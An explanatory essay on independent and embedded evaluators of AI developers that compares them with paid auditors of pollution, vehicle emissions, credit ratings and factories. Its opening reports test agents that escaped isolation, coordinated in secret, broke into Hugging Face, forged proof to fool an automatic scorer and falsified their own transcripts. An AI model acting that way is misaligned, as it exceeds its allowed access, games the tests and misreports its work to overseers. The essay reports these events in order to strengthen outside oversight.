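In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited two METR staff and a contractor to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best public account of what outsiders can learn with deep access.

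The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. Its makers estimate that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

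The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they knew how to forge the proof, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the forgeries would have passed. The agents also researched how to falsify their own records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small experiments.

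Tests of OpenAI's public models would have revealed little of this, because about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators relied on the archive of messages, about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

The outside evaluators also needed more time than OpenAI first planned. They began with two days on site and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set. They didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of an agent. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation that traced such behaviour back to training could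 take weeks or months.

OpenAI set the dates in scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to its own systems. Its planned repairs were also out of scope. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in.

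There was so much material that the investigators gave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent of the attackers. One copy missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They saw no sign that the copies had lied, but could not rule it out.

### Desks inside the developers

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo would gain work if companies took on embedded evaluators, but METR's findings support the point. Evaluators who work inside a company can follow a model through training and see how staff use it before release.

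On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR, in October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November, including Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table combines the developers' terms with details from the evaluators.

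| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks; also METR and Goodfire |
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, records and staff |
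| Payment | METR's standard policy is to take none | None to Transluce; METR's policy is the same |
| Redaction | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request a delay |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, presents Anthropic's lack of a veto as the main news. It is a real change, because Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic block their review altogether. The METR team also works with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

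OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will review some of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception, using a handful of models, many transcripts and the raw chains of thought. They can ask for more, and OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

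Under its terms with OpenAI, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The same rule would have prevented METR from publishing most of what it found in August, since nearly all the agents it studied were copies of such a model.

Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine their own training or supervision. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the right to explain publicly the limits of its work is an essential part of the deal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports one such limit, which is that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the team but is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk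 to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. That conclusion is fair, given Transluce's own description of its access.

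### What the deeper access has produced

METR published its first findings from the deeper access at Anthropic on 5 November. They cover how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which could let the company build more powerful models faster than it can make them safe. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI.

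Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing.

A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

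Anthropic removed nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, even though it could have blocked the whole text. This is probably because the review drew only on a risk report that Anthropic had written, while the November team had seen extensive private data. Better access gives an evaluator firmer grounds for her conclusion but may leave her with less evidence she can share. If that evidence consists of a developer's secrets, a right to publish without a veto guarantees the public an informed opinion but little of the evidence behind it.

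### Does closeness help or corrupt?

Chiodo sees both benefits and risks in embedding auditors in the companies they audit. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with nothing, because she mainly needs access to people. An engineer can tell her in two minutes which document matters. But Chiodo also described how auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

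Evaluators can have ties to an AI company before they work inside it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to check it, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks is weak on this point, because the law gives bank supervisors their powers and a bank can't ask them to leave.

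There is some evidence that METR still disagrees with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator anxious to please would probably have left that out. One disagreement within weeks of moving in does not show how METR will write after two years of regular contact with Anthropic's staff, when cultural capture would be more likely.

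Evaluators' fear of losing access may be a bigger problem than friendship with the developer's staff. Wijk and colleagues felt a version of this fear after six days at OpenAI, which is hardly enough time to form close ties. Rotating evaluators regularly and barring them from taking a job with the developer soon afterwards would help against friendship, and OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. But these measures don't help against the fear, because the developer can still decide not to renew the agreement. OpenAI's restrictions on conversations are a poor compromise because they reduce the chance of friendship by giving up much of what makes embedding useful.

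### Evaluators as businesses

METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI for this work. For its August investigation, METR did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by METR's estimate. Brundage and colleagues think a whole basic audit would cost about that much. The free use did not cover salaries, and the investigators used it all on OpenAI's own case. But they could not have got through the transcripts without it, so METR depended on OpenAI for the means to do the work as well as for permission.

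Other evaluators sell products. Apollo describes its pilot at OpenAI on its website, where it also invites visitors to try its product, Watcher. This doesn't necessarily bias Apollo's findings, but alarming findings might help it sell Watcher.

Anthropic's agreement with the consultancy Accenture is the most commercial arrangement so far. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and try to break them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic concedes that the money should come from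 a shared pool or from governments, but neither source exists yet.

A month later, Anthropic published its criteria for evaluators. Under these, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees may be a small part of its income. But it also earns money by helping businesses install AI, and a damning report on Claude could upset its clients as well as Anthropic. An evaluator can own no shares in a company and still have a good deal to lose from an unfavourable finding.

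Ownership of the evaluator can create the same conflict. Faculty belongs to a group that buys and deploys the models it will test. The conflict would be plainer if a developer bought a testing firm outright. The firm's later reports on that developer would be first-party work, even if published under the firm's own name. Rival developers would have good reason to stop showing the firm their unreleased models. The new owner would also get the firm's unpublished test tasks and could train its models on them, which would spoil those tasks for any evaluator who had shared them.

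## Who pays the auditor, and what other industries show

A company that pays for its own audit can usually hire a different auditor the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to play down findings the company would rather not publish. The same conflict exists in much older markets, such as pollution checks, vehicle tests, credit ratings and factory inspections, where economists have measured how far it distorts the results.

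### The auditor's choice as an inequality

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault. If she reports it, the client may leave, and she loses the fees she expected in later years. If she leaves it out, she keeps the client, but somebody may discover the omission and make her pay for it through damages, a lost licence or lost customers. If she cares only about money, she will report the fault when:

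pL > qV

Here p is the chance that somebody exposes a lenient report, L is what the auditor then loses, q is the chance that an unfavorable report drives the client away, and V is the value of that client's future fees.

The auditor's incentive to be honest depends heavily on p, the chance that a lenient report is exposed. Suppose a client is worth $400,000 in future fees and has an even chance of leaving after an honest report. Honesty then costs the auditor $200,000 on average. If 2 per cent of lenient reports come to light, honesty is more profitable only if exposure would cost her more than $10 million. At 20 per cent, the threshold falls to $1 million.

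If a small firm is worth $2 million and its owners risk only what they have put in, they can lose at most $2 million, not $10 million. The chance of being caught, p, then has to exceed 10 per cent before honesty is more profitable. The threat of enormous damages therefore does little to discipline a small auditor who expects nobody to check.

The inequality leaves out conscience, which keeps many auditors honest even when dishonesty would earn them more. It also leaves out the cost of the work. An auditor who has already decided to pass the client can skip the tests, and what she saves belongs on the right-hand side with qV. The pressure can also be unconscious, and an auditor who would never lie may still decide that a borderline result isn't worth mentioning.

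### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

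The plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the readings, though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

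The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the rule. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
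- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

With random assignment and a flat fee, auditors had little risk of losing work over an unfavorable report, because the plant could no longer dismiss them for it. Repeat visits made a false report more likely to be caught, and accuracy payments increased what an auditor stood to lose if it was.

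Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. When engineers measured the same plants, 59 per cent exceeded it. Suspiciously, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and a plant just under the limit attracts little attention from a regulator. Among the engineers' readings, 19 per cent fell in that range.

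The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent across all pollutants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from better auditors. Some false reporting remained. Under the new system, 39 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers' readings.

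The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, although the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for extreme cases. About a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off as a penalty at least once in the year before the trial. Honest audits would probably have had less effect if nobody had acted on them.

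Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so nobody can tell how much the pooled payment achieved by itself. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat visits, and a reputation for leniency would still win auditors clients if they weren't assigned at random. Reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy payments began. This suggests that the payments helped, but it is weaker evidence because they began at all the treated plants at the same time.

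The trial was easier to run than a permanent scheme would be because the researchers raised the money for the pool and the regulator was a willing partner. The regulator approved the changes in advance and was part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Since the researchers raised the money, the trial does not show whether an industry would agree to pay.

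### Emissions tests and the effect of rivals

Competition can give auditors a reason to pass customers who should fail, although governments that want more AI auditors often hope it will improve the service. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined the effect of competition using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 private facilities in New York State, mostly garages, petrol stations and car dealers. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so facilities could not compete on price, but they could attract customers by passing cars that should fail.

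Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so with one more rival nearby, a garage passed roughly one in every hundred cars that it would otherwise have failed.

Nobody assigned the garages to their locations at random, so busy areas might differ in other ways. But the details fit the explanation that garages were trying to keep customers:

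- Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- The effect was strong for cars from before the 2001 model year, whose test is easier to manipulate, and almost absent for newer ones.
- Owners of luxury cars, who seldom switch garages, received no extra leniency.
- Newly opened garages, which had to win customers quickly, responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

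The study also gives rough sizes for the terms in the inequality. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year, so q was modest. But V was far larger than the test fee, because loyal customers also paid for repairs. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of such bills as gross margin. An AI auditor that hopes to sell advice later is in a similar position, and even a cheap audit can put a lot of future income at risk.

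New York officials inspected test facilities nearly 7,000 times in 2010, sometimes undercover. They revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, less than 2 per cent of the facilities in total. That was a facility's risk of losing its licence, even temporarily, over a whole year, and the risk from passing any one car was much smaller.

### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974, so for four years the two rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this period to measure the effect of the switch.

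Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors still paid S&P and issuers already paid Moody's, S&P's ratings were lower. Once issuers paid both agencies, the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which Jiang and colleagues calculate saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, such as when it could expect a high fee.

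Higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and concludes that ratings became more informative. Agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, and companies with the more optimistic ratings later earned higher profits. The paper suggests this happened because companies share more private information with agencies they have contracts with.

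Both accounts may be partly right, because a company with weak credit gains the most from a flattering rating and may also have the most to explain. The second account is a respectable argument for letting AI developers pay their auditors, who need private information even more than rating agencies do. But developers can give auditors access without paying them, as METR's unpaid work for developers shows.

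*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines what happened when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor to S&P and Moody's. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share grew more, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond prices less well.

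S&P's ratings also became worse at separating safe companies from risky ones. In one calculation, in industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as sound. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

One explanation is that an agency protects its reputation because the reputation will earn money later. If a rival will take part of that money, the agency has less reason to protect its reputation. In the inequality, competition then lowers L as well as raising q.

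Other economists dispute the finding. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. A study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, found that ratings by S&P and Moody's rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators reduced rating inflation. The evidence that competition makes assessments less honest is stronger for garages than for rating agencies, perhaps because a driver has no use for an accurate test, while a bond issuer needs investors to believe the rating.

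### Factory audits

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. The brand, the factory or the factory's agent may pay for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009.

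When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. The analysis compares audits of the same factory, so the difference isn't simply due to better factories paying for their own audits. This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because the researchers mainly studied the auditors' experience, training and sex, and included the payer only to keep it from distorting those results. Also, nobody rechecked the factories to establish the true number of violations.

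An effect of 8 per cent is small compared with what happened in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit, and they read the reports. An auditor who pleased a factory by missing violations could lose the brand's business, which was worth far more than the factory's. In Gujarat, the regulator barely looked at the audit reports, so auditors had to satisfy only the plant.

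The study also shows that money is only one source of leniency. Auditors reported 4 per cent fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Better-trained teams found more violations, and four extra training courses for the most highly trained member were associated with about as large a difference as a change in who paid. An AI auditor who takes no money from a developer can still overlook problems because of familiarity with the developer or inexperience.

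Such an audit can fail badly. In 2012, a factory in Pakistan received a certificate under SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

### Enron and the PIP implants

Arthur Andersen's work for Enron shows that an auditor's valuable reputation does not protect readers of its audits if the wrong person makes the decision. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, just over half of it for non-audit services. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. When one of the firm's technical experts objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account.

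Enron brought in roughly 0.6 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year. The firm as a whole stood to lose far more from a failed audit than from losing Enron as a client. But the partner in charge of the account in Houston had built his career on Enron and would have suffered most from losing it. After Enron collapsed, a court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm gave up auditing listed companies. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, almost nothing remained of the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people.

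In the second failure, a client deceived its certifier. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, paid the German company TÜV Rheinland to certify its quality system. For years, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. It knew when inspectors were coming, and its staff hid the evidence before each visit. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

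Paid auditing can reward shallow work even when nobody writes a dishonest report, so TÜV Rheinland need not have knowingly looked away to keep a client. European law did not then require it to test the implants or make unannounced visits, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2017. A certifier that volunteered for such checks would have been more expensive and less welcome to manufacturers, who could choose among dozens of competitors.

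Liability was also slow and uncertain. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against the certifier in 2017, but a French appeal court found it negligent in 2021. An auditor deciding how hard to look would have had trouble estimating L, and most of it would have arrived more than ten years later. The EU now requires certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits, which deals with p directly.

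### When paid auditing works

Defenders of paid auditing reply that an auditor's only valuable product is its credibility. A clean report from a firm that passes everybody is worth nothing, so a company with good controls should want a strict auditor. The same banks, investors and customers read an auditor's reports year after year and can stop trusting them. Becker and Milbourn quote S&P telling an analyst in 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues".

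The financial crisis showed the limits of that argument the next year. S&P and its rivals had given top ratings to large numbers of securities built from American mortgages, many of which collapsed. But the agencies' ratings of ordinary corporate bonds had been fairly useful for decades under the same payment model.

The difference lay partly in how quickly readers could detect a mistake. Corporate bonds have a long record of public defaults, and investors can check ratings against bond prices every day. Thousands of companies issue these bonds, so an agency can risk losing one as a client. The mortgage securities were new and complicated, and a few banks supplied much of the business of rating them. Reputation best keeps raters careful when errors come to light soon, readers have other information to compare, and no rater depends on a single client.

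Liability can replace reputation as a check on auditors when people rely on a report only once. It works only if those people can sue and the auditor can pay. In the English case *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had used the accounts to decide whether to buy its shares. A rejected job applicant who had never seen the audit of a hiring tool would probably find it even harder to sue successfully. The auditor's contract may also cap what the client itself can recover.

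Auditors sometimes give unfavorable reports on the companies that pay them, as the first audits under the Digital Services Act showed. Because the law set platforms' duties and required an audit every year, a platform that changed its auditor would have risked a similar report from the next one.

### Other ways to pay for AI audits

Philanthropy and payments from developers currently fund AI evaluators. In an appendix on the risks of "auditee pays", Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives and say that even a small levy could pay for many more audits. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they recommend no model because there is little evidence about how the alternatives perform. The Gujarat trial is one of the few sources of such evidence.

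| Source of money | Who could punish a strict auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary industry fund | The fund's managers, whom developers may appoint | No single developer can withhold the fee | Developers can leave, and may all prefer mild audits |
| Compulsory levy | The body that spends the money | Steady income whatever the findings | Needs legislation and a trusted body to run it |
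| Insurers | The insurer | The payer bears some of the losses | Covers only insured harms |
| Users | Large customers | The payer needs the information | Others can use the report without paying |
| Philanthropy | Donors | No fee from the developer | Donors can lose interest or favour certain risks |

Paying auditors from a pool does little if the developer still picks the auditor. The auditor still loses the work when the developer prefers somebody else, so q and V stay the same. Taking away the developer's choice matters more. A regulator could assign auditors under any of these payment models, even one in which the developer pays a fixed fee directly. One drawback of assignment is that a developer may get an auditor who knows little about its particular systems.

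A levy need not be large. If five developers with combined revenue of $60 billion a year paid 0.02 per cent of it, they would raise $12 million. That would fund 20 audits at $600,000 each, the top of the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the lowest assurance level. Deciding who spends the money would be harder than raising it. If the developers control the board that spends it, they can cut off funding to a troublesome auditor together instead of separately. If a regulator controls the board, the auditor may hesitate to criticise a company or policy that the government favours.

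Insurers have a reason to pay for accurate tests, but only for the kinds of losses their policies cover, as the AIUC example showed. They are therefore unlikely to pay for thorough audits of catastrophic risk.

Users seem the most natural payers because they want to know whether a product works, but they may be unable to stop others from using the results for free. Credit rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in the 1970s, and a common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. An employer that paid to audit a CV-screening tool would have the same problem if its competitors could read the report. It could keep the report private, but then applicants would learn nothing from it.

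Users may also want a particular answer. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors lean towards ratings that suit their clients' positions, though scrutiny from sophisticated investors can counteract this. An employer that has already installed a hiring tool and cut its recruitment staff has little wish to hear that the tool is biased. Job applicants want any bias found but are in no position to hire an auditor.

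Auditors funded by philanthropy don't depend on a fee from the company they audit, but they can still fear losing access, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. V in the inequality then stands for the value of being given access again, which may matter more to a research organisation than money. None of the payment models in the table solves this problem, but a legal right of access would.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

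CV-screening companies resemble the plants in Gujarat in that there are many of them, an auditor can survive losing one as a client, and a second auditor can repeat a bias calculation on the same records. A city that already requires bias audits could copy most of the Gujarat system by assigning auditors, fixing their fee and having someone recalculate a fifth of the ratios. Whoever rechecks them would need the original hiring records, because the vendor's summary might leave out some applicants.

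Frontier developers are a much harder case, partly because there are so few of them. An evaluator with five possible clients can't risk losing any of them. Auditors are just as scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, many of them for governments. Private evaluators also specialise, for instance in deception or biological risks. A regulator that wanted to assign one at random might find only two qualified candidates, one of which had advised the developer the year before.

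The Gujarat system also depended on a measurement that everyone accepted. The engineers repeated the auditor's reading at the same chimney with the same instruments a few days later, so a large difference pointed to a false report. By contrast, two honest AI evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerously good at planning an attack because they chose different tasks. If their pay depended on agreeing with a second evaluator, both would have a reason to use the most conventional tests and report the expected answer. Developers add to the problem when their claims about safeguards are too vague to verify.

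Someone can fairly recheck parts of an AI audit by rerunning recorded tests, rescoring a sample of transcripts or confirming that the auditor read the documents she cites. Duflo and colleagues also mention a contract proposed in economic theory, in which the person paying for the monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could similarly have a developer plant a known flaw in a copy of its model and give that copy to the auditor. If the auditor missed the flaw, her work was careless or her methods were weak. Finding it would show some skill, though real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

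The biggest weakness in the comparison with other industries is that AI failures can stay hidden. Bond defaults are public, and smoke emissions can be measured again. But a qualified applicant rejected by a CV-screening tool seldom learns why, and a frontier model's dangerous ability may go unnoticed until somebody uses it. By then, the developer may have replaced the model, and nobody will know whether the auditor should have found the problem. If this lowers the chance of exposure (p) to 0.2 per cent in the illustrative case, the evaluator's loss from exposure (L) has to exceed $100 million before honesty is more profitable. Few evaluators could lose that much. Paying them from a levy or a pool would therefore reduce the temptation to be dishonest, but it would not make careless audits easier to detect.

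## Who checks the auditors

Even an auditor with no reason to please the company may lack the skill to find a fault, or may skip tests because nobody will notice. Governments and professions check auditors in several ways, and each catches different failings.

| Check | What the checker looks at | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Names, contact details, stated methods | Sellers who hide who they are or how they work | Incompetence and dishonesty |
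| Professional qualification | What a person knows on the day of the exam | People without the basic knowledge | Corners cut later, under pressure from a client |
| Accreditation | A firm's procedures, staff and a few of its audits | Firms with no proper method | What auditors do when nobody is watching |
| Inspection of finished audits | The auditor's files | Missing tests, and conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Faults that the usual methods can't find |
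| Liability | A failed audit, after somebody has suffered harm | Serious failures with a victim who can sue | Harm that nobody traces to the audit |
| Public reporting | The published report | Narrow scope, missing figures | False figures, and anything the company removed |

Suppose an evaluator reports that an AI agent passed 300 tests without inventing a reference, but she ran only 60. She could still be on a public register, hold a good qualification and work for an accredited firm. An accreditor who watched her on another job would have seen her do everything properly. An inspector who asked for the 300 transcripts would probably discover the problem in an afternoon. But if she had run all 300 tests on short tasks, although customers mostly give the agent long ones, her file would look complete, and only an inspector who knew how customers use the product would object.

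### Accreditation of certifiers

The most developed of these arrangements covers firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, examine a certifier's procedures, read some of its files and watch its auditors at work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out what these bodies should expect of certifiers. It adds rules to the general standard for certifiers on what auditors of AI management systems must know and how to calculate the length of an audit. The rules on length make it harder for a certifier to win clients by offering a much shorter audit than they need.

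Certifiers pay their accreditors, so the conflict of interest between auditor and client also exists between accreditor and certifier. It is milder in Britain and the EU, where each country has a single national accreditation body and a certifier can't easily switch to a more lenient one. The United States has several accreditation bodies. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 is voluntary and covers only the certification of management systems. It doesn't show whether a firm is good at red teaming or bias audits.

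### California's register of auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) quotes him as saying that recent incidents reinforced the need for safeguards.

The first law requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with California law.

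The law bans only some AI audits by unregistered people, although the Transparency Coalition, which supported it, describes it as a ban on all of them. It would cover an audit of whether a frontier developer follows the safety framework that California makes it write, but probably not a test of how well a model answers questions about viruses. In another respect the ban may be too wide. It applies to any "person", which read literally could include a company's own compliance staff, although the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party.

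To register, an auditor must supply its contact details, any certificates it holds, a list of the California laws it audits under and a description of up to 500 words. It must also supply a written procedure that names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The law requires no exam or minimum experience. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, which is a wise requirement because clients may well mistake it for one.

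The law's conduct rules do more than the register itself:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed or operated for the client.
- People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client until their part in it is over.
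- A firm may not assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit, as an employee of the client, in the previous 12 months.

The ban on self-review is clearer than anything in the Illinois law, but the rule on auditors taking jobs with clients became weaker as the bill progressed. Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, while the final version lets an auditor start negotiating for a job the day she finishes. An evaluator who hopes to work at a frontier developer has a reason to be agreeable long before she applies.

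The auditor must give the client a report that covers the audit's scope, its results, the supporting evidence and anything she could not examine. Where appropriate, the report must also describe measures that would fix each deficiency. This requirement is in tension with the ban on self-review, because a Californian auditor may have to recommend specific solutions and could return the next year to check whether they worked. A certifier of management systems is not allowed to give a client specific solutions. The agency or a court would have to decide when a recommendation is detailed enough to count as the auditor's own design.

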